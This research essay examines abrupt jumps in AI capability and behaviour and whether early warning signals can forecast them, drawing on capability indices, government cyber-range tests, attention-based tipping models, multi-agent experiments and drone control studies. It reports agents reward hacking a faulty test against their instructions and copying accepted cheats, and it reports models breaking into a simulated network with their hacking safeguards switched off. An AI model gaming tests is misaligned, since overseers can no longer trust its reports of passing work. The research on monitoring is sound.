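If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and failures are independent, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task in 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step it finishes 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 95% of the time. A model that improves from 90% to 99% may look only slightly better on a test of single steps, even though it has become useful for the whole task.

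How abrupt this looks depends on how much the error rate falls between releases. If each release halves it, the change takes several releases:

| Success per step (%) | Success on 50 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0.5 |
| 95 | 8 |
| 97.5 | 28 |
| 98.75 | 53 |
| 99.375 | 73 |

Halving a small per-step error rate raises the success rate on the whole task from x to about √x. The gain is largest when success rises from 25% to 50%, so one halving never adds much more than 25 percentage points. This limit holds for any number of steps. A 500-step task becomes feasible about three halvings later than a 50-step one, but its success rate rises no faster with each halving. A leap from near zero to near 100% in one release needs a much larger fall in errors, or something that this simple calculation leaves out.

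Learning to correct errors can produce a jump in ability. If a model that succeeds on 90% of steps learns to notice each failure and try once more, its failure rate per step falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%, because a step now fails only when both attempts fail.

### A mostly smooth index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from over three dozen tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, because single tests keep becoming too easy to separate the best models. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the top score on the index has since risen by a steady 14 points a year, while the rate for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year.

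So the main departure from a single smooth trend is a change of slope. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the slope rose in April 2024 from about 8 to about 15 points a year. Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in four different measures and found it in three. The fourth, based on a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, fitted a single straight line, but it had little data from before the reasoning models.

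In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the overall trend obscures separate changes at individual companies. The rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024, but not until late 2025 for Anthropic's. In nostalgebraist's view, each company's rate of improvement rose once, when it adopted large-scale training in reasoning. Others attribute the later change to AI agents helping with AI research.

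A change in the rate of progress also takes time to detect. Epoch AI gave o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, a score of 137, with a 90% interval from 133 to 138. If progress speeds up from 6 to 14 points a year, the extra 8 points a year take more than seven months to add up to the 5-point width of that interval.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous high. Extending the 14-point trend from o1-mini or from o3, released in April 2025, gives an expected score of 167 to 169 for that date, so Fable 5.2 was about four to six months ahead of the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the jump notable but "just one data point".

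An index can rise smoothly even when particular abilities change abruptly. If dozens of abilities each appear suddenly but at different times, their average rises fairly steadily. The 2025 survey cites early work by Ganguli and colleagues, which found that language models' overall loss fell predictably while their scores on individual tasks jumped.

### A steeper record on paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

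A doubling in the number of acceptable projects need not conflict with a gain of only five points on Epoch AI's index. If a project is a chain of steps that must all succeed, going from 21% to 41% requires the error rate per step to fall by only about 43%. The whole rise from 2.5% to 41% requires it to fall to about a quarter of its former level in 13 months. These figures are rough, because real projects vary in length and difficulty.

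A high score does not mean that a model has become dependable at real work. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index.

### A network that fell all at once

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded the most abrupt recent jump. It builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's hardest range so far, which simulates the network of a fictional research company. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

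Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that AISI expected it to stay difficult for some time. Models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had already revised its forecasts upwards several times that year.

The models had to recover the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research part of the network. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. The test was easier than a real attack in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists along with the models' times and costs:

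- AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automated protection but no security staff responding to attacks, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons.
- A mistake in the router settings let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. None of this explains the difference between the models, since Sol failed under similar conditions. However, AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

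Part of the abruptness comes from the scoring. On The Last Ones, an earlier and easier range with a 32-step attack, AISI plotted the average number of steps completed, which gives credit for partial progress. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the attack, averaged 22. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version did so in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. When AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on this range, the model could nearly complete it, according to The Decoder. Progress on The Last Ones therefore looks fairly gradual, but steps can't be counted this way on a range with no planted route, because it has no fixed list of them.

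Compounding errors explain less of the jump to eleven successes in eleven runs. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%. If Sol's true rate was 5%, errors would have to fall by a factor of about 11 to reach 76% in the simple model of a chain of steps. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a smaller improvement on other tasks. On a set of complete attacks with many stages, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which would take a factor of about 2.5 in the same model.

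One likely reason for the difference is that every run faced the same network. A single obstacle that Sol could not overcome would have stopped all its attempts, and a model that could overcome it might succeed every time. The average success rate across many different networks would probably rise more smoothly. AISI also observed both Astra models doing what it calls "original and experimental security research", such as forming hypotheses, testing them and building tools. It had not seen this kind of research in its earlier ranges.

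Progress became gradual again once the success rate had reached its limit. A typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Time and cost are useful continuous measures only after a model has started to succeed.

### Looking for critical slowing down between releases

A series of model releases is poorly suited to detecting critical slowing down, mainly because the best AI score keeps rising and has no equilibrium to return to.

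Subtracting the trend from the top score and studying the deviations creates a false recovery. The top score is a record, so it never falls. After a model such as Fable 5.2 scores well above the trend, the record stays where it is until another model beats it, while the trend line keeps rising by 14 points a year. The speed at which the deviation shrinks therefore depends on the trend and the timing of the next release, not on stability.

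There is also little sign of a second stable state. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, an ability depends on the model's scale and training. The response is steep but has no hysteresis, since a developer who went back to the smaller scale would get a model without the ability, and the change would reverse at about the same point. If the control parameter is training computation, it changes in large steps rather than drifting slowly, and nobody can observe a model halfway between two releases.

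The data are also far too sparse. Epoch AI's table of record-setting reasoning models begins with four records in seven months. At that pace, collecting 50 records at each of two stages would take about 20 years. Even 50 were too few for a reliable comparison in the fold example, and with 10 at each stage, the sampling error in that example would be nearly twice the change in autocorrelation.

Test developers also replace tests that have become too easy, and in November 2026 Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind its index, although this moved the scores of stronger models by only about one point on average. Even an unchanged test can produce a false signal if it is scored as pass or fail. The variance of such a score is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. As p rises from 5% to 50%, the variance grows about fivefold, which an analyst might mistake for a loss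 of stability. The variance then shrinks as success becomes reliable.

Researchers have listed 137 abilities that appeared abruptly in AI models, so there are many past jumps on which to test a warning signal. But a test on these abilities alone would be open to the prosecutor's fallacy, because it wouldn't show how often the signal appears when no jump follows.

### Measuring rare successes

If an ability depends on many steps, an evaluator can measure the steps separately or look for rare successes on the whole task. A model with a 0.5% chance of finishing on each attempt will fail ten attempts in a row about 95% of the time. Around 600 attempts would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. They would total about $100,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt on AISI's network, a small sum for a leading AI company. However, more attempts won't help if the model lacks a skill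 it needs to finish at all.

### Precursor abilities

Another option is to decide in advance which abilities would have to come first. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, call these "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Their method has three steps:

1. Experts identify milestones on the way to some event of concern. Interviewers ask them about limits they know from their own work, such as what current methods cannot do, and turn the answers into milestones.
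2. The experts draw a graph in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first allows progress on the second.
3. They pick out milestones with many outgoing arrows, which would unlock several others, and bottlenecks that block the only route to an important one.

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with AI that matches an average adult on the main mental abilities needed for economically useful work. Using interviews with 25 experts, they found three candidates. The first was the ability to form abstract, separable representations of things, which they expected to support grammar and mathematical reasoning. The second was a flexible memory that can store and revise knowledge. The third was the ability to use concepts that cannot be seen directly, such as number or intention.

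This approach doesn't require an equilibrium or a long record. It resembles Howe's forecast of induction heads, but Howe could measure the precursor precisely and test the warning on control models. "Flexible memory" has no agreed test, so two observers could disagree for years about whether this warning sign had appeared.

The graph may also be wrong. Cremer and Whittlestone drew theirs by themselves and offered it only as an illustration. They expected that poorly understood milestones would turn out to have several parts and that new arrows would change which milestones mattered most. A model might also reach the event by a route missing from the graph. In another illustration, about voter manipulation, they suggested that progress in sentiment analysis, which detects the emotion in a text, might warn of more persuasive social media bots. Large language models learned both sentiment analysis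 and fluent conversation from general training on text, so tracking sentiment analysis would probably have given little separate warning of fluent conversation.

Cremer and Whittlestone prefer some false alarms to a missed change, so they suggest a low threshold for treating a milestone as a canary. They acknowledge that a wrong map could waste attention and that a good one could speed up AI research by showing which problems to solve next. The method also requires people to name in advance the event they fear, and it helps only if there is enough time between the canary and the event. They call for trials of its accuracy.

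The cyber results give some idea of how a more specific canary might perform. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, several months before AISI reported that a model had solved the harder range. This was a warning that ability was rising, but a weak guide to when a model would solve the harder range, because Sol nearly completed The Last Ones and still failed on the harder one.

The ability to do original security research might have been a better warning sign. AISI first saw models do such research in the same runs in which they succeeded, which was too late for a warning, but its earlier ranges had planted routes, so models needed the skill less. Irregular tests a similar skill by having models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Sol, which could not yet break into AISI's network, succeeded on 17% of the challenges rated hard, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on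 39%. The skill could therefore be measured before a model was able to break in, though nobody had established what level of it would be enough.

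## AI behaviour that flips within a conversation or across a group of agents

An AI model can also change its behaviour abruptly while people are using it. Unlike emergent misalignment, which comes from further training, this kind of change happens while the model's weights stay fixed. It comes from the text the model is processing or from randomness in how the model generates words. That text includes the model's own earlier output and sometimes the work of other AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision.

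### From true answers to false ones

A small language model asked whether the Earth is flat may answer correctly for a few sentences, then say that the Earth is flat and keep repeating it. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, traced such switches to how an attention head weighs earlier text, and have refined the account in several later papers.

A model represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers. The dot product of two vectors is found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. It is large when both vectors have large magnitudes and point in similar directions. In the Earth example, A stands for the question, B for good output ("round") and D for bad output ("flat").

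In Johnson and Huo's simplified model, the attention head averages the vectors of everything in the conversation so far, giving more weight to those that best match the latest item. The next output is either B (true) or D (false), whichever has the larger dot product with this average. If the question favours B, the first output is B, which joins the conversation and moves the average towards B. If D has a larger dot product with B than B has with itself, for instance because D is a longer vector, each added B shifts the comparison towards D, and the output eventually becomes false. It stays false if D also has a larger dot product with itself than with B.

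Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, give the number of good outputs before the switch as

n* = Σ (P·B − P·D) exp(P·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T)]

rounded up to a whole number. The sum covers every item P in the conversation before the answer begins. The terms mean the following:

- P·B − P·D is the lead that an item gives to good output over bad.
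- B·D − B·B is the amount by which each good output favours bad output.
- The two exponentials are the relative attention that a prompt item and a good output receive.
- T, the effective temperature, sets how evenly the attention is spread. It comes from the model's design and is not the setting that makes a chatbot's wording more varied.

The top of the fraction is therefore the prompt's total lead for good output, and the bottom is how much of that lead each good output removes. If the top is negative, the output is bad from the start. If the top is positive and the bottom is negative, the output stays good.

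### A worked example

Johnson and Huo illustrate the formula with vectors of only two numbers: A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). The dot products are A·B = 0.32, A·D = 0.21, B·B = 0.64 and B·D = 0.72. If the prompt is A alone and T is 1, then

n* = (0.32 − 0.21)e^0.32 / [(0.72 − 0.64)e^0.64] = 0.1515 / 0.1517 = 0.998

which rounds up to 1. The model gives one true answer and then switches to false ones.

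After the first true answer, the head puts 42% of its attention on the question and 58% on that answer, and D leads B by less than 0.0001, so small changes to the vectors can move the switch. *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) uses similar vectors, with each number within 0.034 of those above, and gets three good outputs instead of one.

Other text in the conversation can also change when the switch happens. If the prompt contains A twice, the formula puts the switch at 2. Adding two items with the vector (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D, brings it forward to 1, while adding two with the vector (−0.2, −0.2) delays it to 4. According to Johnson and Huo, polite words should make almost no difference because they have little to do with either answer, so their vectors' dot products with B and D are close to zero.

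Unlike the approach to a fold, the approach to this threshold is a countdown. Each good output removes the same amount from the lead, and there is no resting state to which the model recovers. If the model always picks the highest-scoring output, nothing fluctuates either. A reader would see only true statements before the first false one, and the variance and autocorrelation of the answers would give no warning. Forecasting the flip therefore depends entirely on calculating the threshold from the model's vectors. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, propose recalculating n* after every turn of a conversation as a live warning. This would take little computing power, but it requires access to the model's internal vectors and examples of good and bad output chosen in advance. Like Hennick and Corlouer's probe set, it could miss a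 kind of bad output that nobody thought to include.

### Eighteen test cases

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six small models with 124 million to 410 million weights, including GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They asked each model three contested questions, including one about the shape of the Earth, for a total of 18 cases. For each question, they obtained B and D by averaging the vectors of six good phrases and six bad ones. They then predicted whether bad output would appear immediately or after a delay.

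The formula was right in 16 of the 18 cases, or 89%. Bad output came immediately in 13 of the 18, so always predicting an immediate switch would have been right 72% of the time, only three fewer cases than the formula. A method with a true accuracy of 72% would get at least 16 out of 18 right about 9% of the time even if the cases were independent, which they aren't, because they share questions and model families. The score also covers only whether the switch was immediate or delayed, which is much easier to predict than the exact value of n*.

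"The Earth is not flat" and "The Earth is flat" have opposite meanings but similar vectors, because they share most of their words. Johnson and Huo compared the vectors with the meaning of whole sentences and found two disagreements, both involving negation.

### Larger models

The later test added a model with 12 billion weights, and the formula was right in 19 of 21 cases. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, caution that this score too is affected because the cases are unevenly split between immediate and delayed and are not independent of one another. They also show that the earlier formula is a special case with a single layer. In their simplified model, further layers delay the switch because each carries more of the original prompt forward.

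This evidence does not show that the formula works for frontier models, whose internal vectors outsiders cannot examine. Johnson and Huo accept that safety training could in principle move good and bad output so far apart that the condition for a switch is never met, but they expect new topics or hostile prompts to restore that condition.

The evidence from commercial chatbots is indirect. In 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who reported psychological harm, a reply was more likely to be undesirable if a larger share of the earlier conversation had been undesirable (an odds ratio of 4.7). Conversation length made no clear difference. This pattern fits the formula Johnson and Huo had published 11 months before these records appeared. But a person who keeps returning to the same delusion could produce a similar pattern, whatever is happening inside the model.

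### Cheating that spreads between agents

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes part of another's context. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study whether reward hacking spreads this way. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The agents were told not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

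When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

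That contrast probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. Agents saw only honest work when none of their teammates had cheated, which would happen most often on problems where cheating was less tempting in the first place. A later experiment avoided this by planting the cheats:

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
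| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The effect is still large, and most of it comes from the first cheat. There is little sign of a critical number of cheaters that a team approaches gradually and that an observer could track. Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. The record still gave those agents working code that passed the test, whatever its label. Warnings from honest agents were more effective if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

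Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the rest, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, when the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

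These experiments show strong positive feedback but not a second stable state. The planted agent never stopped cheating, so the experiments did not test whether the others would return to honest work without it. Within one conversation, the habit carried over to a new problem. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on continuing the same conversation.

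### Committed minorities

Other experiments have found a critical number. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), language models played a naming game. In each turn, two agents from a group of 24 each chose a letter from a short list. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see the results of its last five turns, but its instructions did not mention a wider group. Whole groups still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for most models.

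Ashery and colleagues then added a committed minority of agents that always chose a different letter. When the minority exceeded a certain size, the whole group adopted its letter, while smaller minorities left the group in a mixed state. In controlled experiments with people, this critical mass was about 25% of the group. Among the language models, it ranged from 2% (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67%.

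The threshold, meaning the size of the committed minority needed to change a group's letter, depended on the model and on which letter the group was using. When the only options were Q and M, groups tended to favour one of them, even though single agents with no history showed no clear preference. Moving a group off the favoured letter took a larger committed minority. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the other letter without any committed agents. Testing agents only one at a time would not have revealed the preference or the threshold.

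### A fold in group opinion

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest match to the mathematics of climate tipping. In its experiment, 50 copies of a language model chose between two opinions, such as "cats" and "dogs". At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it all the others' opinions and asked which it supported. The agents had no memory. The group's state is m, the share supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second.

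Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion nearly always followed the same curve:

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. β measures conformity, the tendency to follow the majority, and h measures the model's own bias towards the first opinion. If time is counted in rounds, with one update per agent on average, the group's state changes at the average rate

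dm/dt = tanh(β(m + h)) − m

When β is above 1, there are two stable states until the bias reaches a critical value, where one of them disappears in a fold. When β is 2, the critical bias is 0.266. With the same β and a bias of 0.2, the stable states are at m = 0.98 and m = −0.87, and the unstable state is at m = −0.43. So if more than about 72% of agents start with the opinion disfavoured by the model's bias, the group tends to settle with about 94% holding that opinion.

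De Marzo and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean that a group holds the opposite opinion to the one it would reach from an even start, whether or not that opinion is harmful. This was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

The team also tested for hysteresis by adding stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. They shifted the balance from 30 stubborn agents on one side to 30 on the other and back, and the group flipped at a different point in each direction. In a separate test about gender classification, 35 stubborn agents flipped the group, and it stayed flipped after they left. On a question about energy sources, even 225 could not produce a lasting change, because the model's bias was too strong for a second stable state to exist. Across models and questions, the number of stubborn agents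 needed to flip the group was close to what the theory predicted from β and h, and in some cases it was less than 10% of the group.

De Marzo and colleagues tested where groups tip. They did not test whether groups recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach that point, but their equation implies that they would. The recovery rate is 1 − β(1 − m²). With β at 2, the rate in the disfavoured state falls from 0.83 when the bias is zero to 0.53 at a bias of 0.2 and 0.29 at 0.25. But in a group of 50, random fluctuations would often tip the group before the bias reached the tipping point. At a bias of 0.25, the typical fluctuation in m would be about 0.16, and the unstable state is 0.22 away.

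A developer may not need to wait for such a signal. They can measure the curve for P by showing a single agent made-up lists of other agents' opinions and counting its answers, then calculate the threshold from β and h before any group exists. Like Johnson and Huo's formula, this forecast comes from the mechanism, but it has passed a more demanding test by predicting how many stubborn agents a flip requires. It has not yet been tested on agents that remember earlier exchanges, argue with one another or do real work.

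### A trained warning system

For most large groups, nobody has an equation this simple. Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025), in *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, trained a warning system on past transitions instead. Their data came from r/place, a Reddit event in which people drew pictures on a shared canvas. Each person could change the colour of one pixel every five minutes. In 2022, 10.4 million people made 160 million changes in three and a half days, and communities often attacked and replaced one another's pictures.

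Falmagne and colleagues counted a transition when more than 35% of a picture's pixels differed from their usual colours and this share was at least six times its average over the previous three hours. They described each picture with 175 numbers covering the past seven hours, such as how quickly people repaired attacked pixels and how many newcomers were active. They trained a large set of decision trees on these numbers to estimate the time until the next transition.

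The system detected half of the transitions that were going to occur within the next 20 minutes, with a false-positive rate of 3.6%. It clearly outperformed variance, autocorrelation and the rate of return after an attack, each used alone. When trained only on data from 2022, it did almost as well on the 2023 event, which suggests that what it had learned was not specific to one event.

A false-positive rate of 3.6% produces many false alarms when transitions are rare. The system makes a new estimate every five minutes, or 288 times a day. For a picture that changes abruptly once a day, it would give about ten false warnings and two correct ones daily. For 27% of transitions, its warnings at the 20-minute range were no better than chance.

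An early version of the system also learned to treat stability itself as a warning, because a transition, by definition, had to follow a fairly stable period. Falmagne and colleagues removed this shortcut by training and testing only on moments when the picture was already stable.

The warning signs were mixed. Shortly before a transition, attacked pixels took longer to return to their usual colours, as critical slowing down would predict. Somewhat earlier, they often recovered slightly faster, as defenders made more repairs. Simple pictures and poorly coordinated communities were also at greater risk. Some of these signs are specific to drawing on a shared canvas, and the participants were mostly people, so the trained system itself would not transfer to AI agents.

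The method might work for AI agents, because researchers can run a group of them thousands of times and record every message, including in runs with no abrupt change. But slow drift is harder to count on. An attacker can add committed agents all at once, and in Vaid's experiments a single accepted cheat was enough to change most agents' behaviour by the next round, before any trend could form. A developer would do better to prepare for such fast changes by planting a cheat or a stubborn minority in a test group before deployment and seeing how the others respond. The developer would need to repeat the test for each new model, because the planted cheat that nearly every gpt-5.6-luna agent copied had no effect on Claude Opus 5.5.

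## Drones approaching loss of control

In engineering, loss of control means that a feedback system has become unstable, so the controller's corrections enlarge errors instead of reducing them. This is much narrower than people losing the power to correct or stop AI systems, but researchers can produce it on purpose and record it in detail. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether critical slowing down can warn of this instability in small drones. Marten Scheffer also led the 2009 review of early warning signals. *PNAS* published the drone study in July 2026 as *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*.

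### How a controller hides damage

The drones were quadrotors, small helicopters with four propellers. A quadrotor's controller is a program that compares sensor readings with the desired flight and adjusts the speed of each propeller, in this case up to 1,000 times a second. If a propeller loses part of a blade, it produces less lift, so the controller spins it faster to keep the drone on its path, and someone watching the flight may not notice the damage.

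The damage also makes the corrections less reliable. A broken blade vibrates, the drone's motion sensors pick up the vibration, and the controller reacts to readings that are mostly noise. Filters remove some of this noise but add a delay. A correction that arrives after the drone has begun to swing back can push it further in the direction it is already moving.

Van Beers and colleagues illustrate the effect of delay with a weight on a spring. The controller tries to hold the weight at position zero, using a motor that responds slowly:

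dx/dt = v

dv/dt = u − 0.9v − 0.8x

du/dt = −(Kx + u)/5

Here x is the weight's position, v its velocity, u the motor's force and K the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. In these equations, the recovery rate falls from 0.37 per second at K = 0.5 to 0.22 at K = 1.5 and 0.09 at K = 3. It reaches zero at K = 4.59, and above that gain any disturbance grows into ever wider swings. The weight's resting position is the same at every gain, so an observer who checked only the average position would see no change as K approached 4.59.

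This is not a fold, because it involves no second stable state. But the recovery rate still falls to zero, so autocorrelation should rise as it does near a fold, and it did in simulations of the spring.

### The 247 flights

The main drone, DragonFly, weighed about half a kilogram and flew by itself. With about 30% damage to one propeller, it consistently lost control and climbed away while its rotor speeds swung violently. The team therefore tested it at 0%, 10% and 15% damage. At 10% it followed its path almost as well as an undamaged drone, but at 15% it occasionally lost control during demanding manoeuvres.

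The team completed 50 flights without damage, 105 with 10% damage and 92 with 15% damage, each lasting about a minute. The drone hovered, circled or flew between the corners of a rectangle, sometimes in the wind from a large fan. The team used the rotor speeds as the warning signal because they show how hard the controller is working. They removed slow changes from the speeds and calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation in a moving window of 0.6 seconds. This autocorrelation rises as recovery slows. Each flight supplied four readings, the median autocorrelation for each rotor.

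Van Beers and colleagues report the difference as a probability of superiority. This is the chance that a randomly chosen reading from the damaged flights is higher than a randomly chosen reading from the undamaged flights, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to be higher, and 1 means that every damaged reading is higher than every undamaged one.

| Damaged propeller | 10% damage | 15% damage |
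|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Front | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Rear | 0.64 | 0.83 |

The result for front propellers at 10% damage could be due to chance. The rear propellers probably mattered more because the battery sits at the back, so they carry more of the weight.

The damaged and undamaged readings still overlap a great deal. If both followed bell curves of equal width, a probability of superiority of 0.59 (at 10% damage) would mean an overlap of about 87%, and 0.76 (at 15% damage) an overlap of about 62%. An alarm that went off for 5% of undamaged readings would catch about 9% of readings at 10% damage and 26% at 15%. These figures are approximate because the damaged readings were more spread out than the undamaged ones. They suggest that damage clearly changes the average reading, but that a single reading is weak evidence of whether a particular drone is damaged.

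Autocorrelation also changed little. From a baseline near 0.5, it typically rose by 0.006 at 10% damage and 0.027 at 15%, whereas in theory it should approach 1 at the threshold. This may be partly because the medians leave out brief peaks during aggressive manoeuvres, when the damaged drone came closest to instability.

The team treated the four rotor readings from each flight as independent, although the rotors shared the same drone, battery and wind, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported. They also excluded flights that ended in a crash, and some tasks at 15% damage led to so many failures that the team could not complete all the planned flights. Leaving out the least stable flights probably makes the signal look weaker than it is.

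### A second drone and later tests

A second drone, HoverFly, had a similar frame but different control software and a human pilot. It could still hover with 55% damage to a propeller, partly because its controller relied less on the sensors that vibration disturbs most. Autocorrelation also rose with damage in this drone, but only at higher levels of damage. This suggests that the signal reflects the stability of the drone and controller together, not just blade damage. However, HoverFly was also much lighter than DragonFly, so the software was not the only difference.

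Van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of a controller masking a problem in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*. They simulated a cart that moves to keep a pole upright. When they made the force that topples the pole four times as strong, the average error in the pole's angle hardly changed, but the typical autocorrelation rose from 0.73 to 0.79. At six times the original strength, the pole fell in 98 of 100 simulations.

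The same paper shows that a weakness may not show up during an easy task. When one rotor of a real drone had lost about 14.5% of its thrust, autocorrelation during hovering was no higher than in a healthy drone. It was higher only when the drone flew a figure of eight. With a 21.5% loss, autocorrelation was higher even in hover, and all five figure-of-eight flights ended in a crash or involved uncontrolled climbs.

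Another follow-up, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026), tried to forecast when control would fail. It used records of 91 failures on four drones, most of them caused deliberately by a very fast spin. On one drone, the alarm caught all 34 failures but also went off in 2 of 11 normal flights. On another, it warned an average of 0.44 seconds ahead, which is useful to a controller that acts thousands of times a second but not to a human pilot.

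The team then tried the alarm on two drones they had not tuned it for, using each drone's normal flights as a baseline. It caught all eight failures, but its forecasts of when they would happen were off by an average of 0.7 seconds on one drone and 3.1 seconds on the other. The alarm's ability to detect a loss of stability therefore carried over to new drones better than its ability to predict when they would fail.

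### Limits of the signal

Van Beers and colleagues acknowledge that the signal does not show how much more damage a drone can take. It doesn't identify the cause of the instability either, so it gives little guidance on how to prevent a failure. In the fan tests, wind raised autocorrelation much as moderate damage did.

The method also needs a baseline from a drone that is far from instability. A drone that is already close to instability when new may fail before the signal changes noticeably. The monitored variable must also be informative and measured often enough. The team recommends starting with the controller's output, because it shows how much control effort is needed to keep the system stable.

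Honey bees may show why the choice of what to measure matters. They keep the temperature of their hive steady, much as a drone keeps to its path, but *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that this slowing was not a useful warning of colony collapse. The bees' heating effort might be a better warning sign.

In most other respects, the drone is close to an ideal case for these signals. It recovers quickly, its sensors supply about 30,000 readings per rotor in a one-minute flight, and researchers can compare many failures with many healthy flights. The damage also stayed fixed during each of the 247 flights, so drift was not a problem. But the main experiment therefore compared separate levels of damage and did not follow one drone as its propeller gradually wore out.

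### A recovery test for a supervised AI agent

Suppose an AI agent works on a software project for several hours while people and monitoring programs check and correct it. The agent is like the drone, and its supervisors are like the controller. A similar test would need a variable to measure, a small disturbance and a definition of recovery.

The quality of the finished work would be a poor variable to monitor. Supervisors might keep it high by correcting the agent more and more often, just as the controller kept a damaged drone on its path. The drone results support measuring the corrections instead, including how many the agent needs and how long it keeps departing from its instructions after each one. For a group of agents, disagreement is another candidate. In the theoretical model in *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026), agents recover from disagreement more slowly as coordination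 approaches breakdown.

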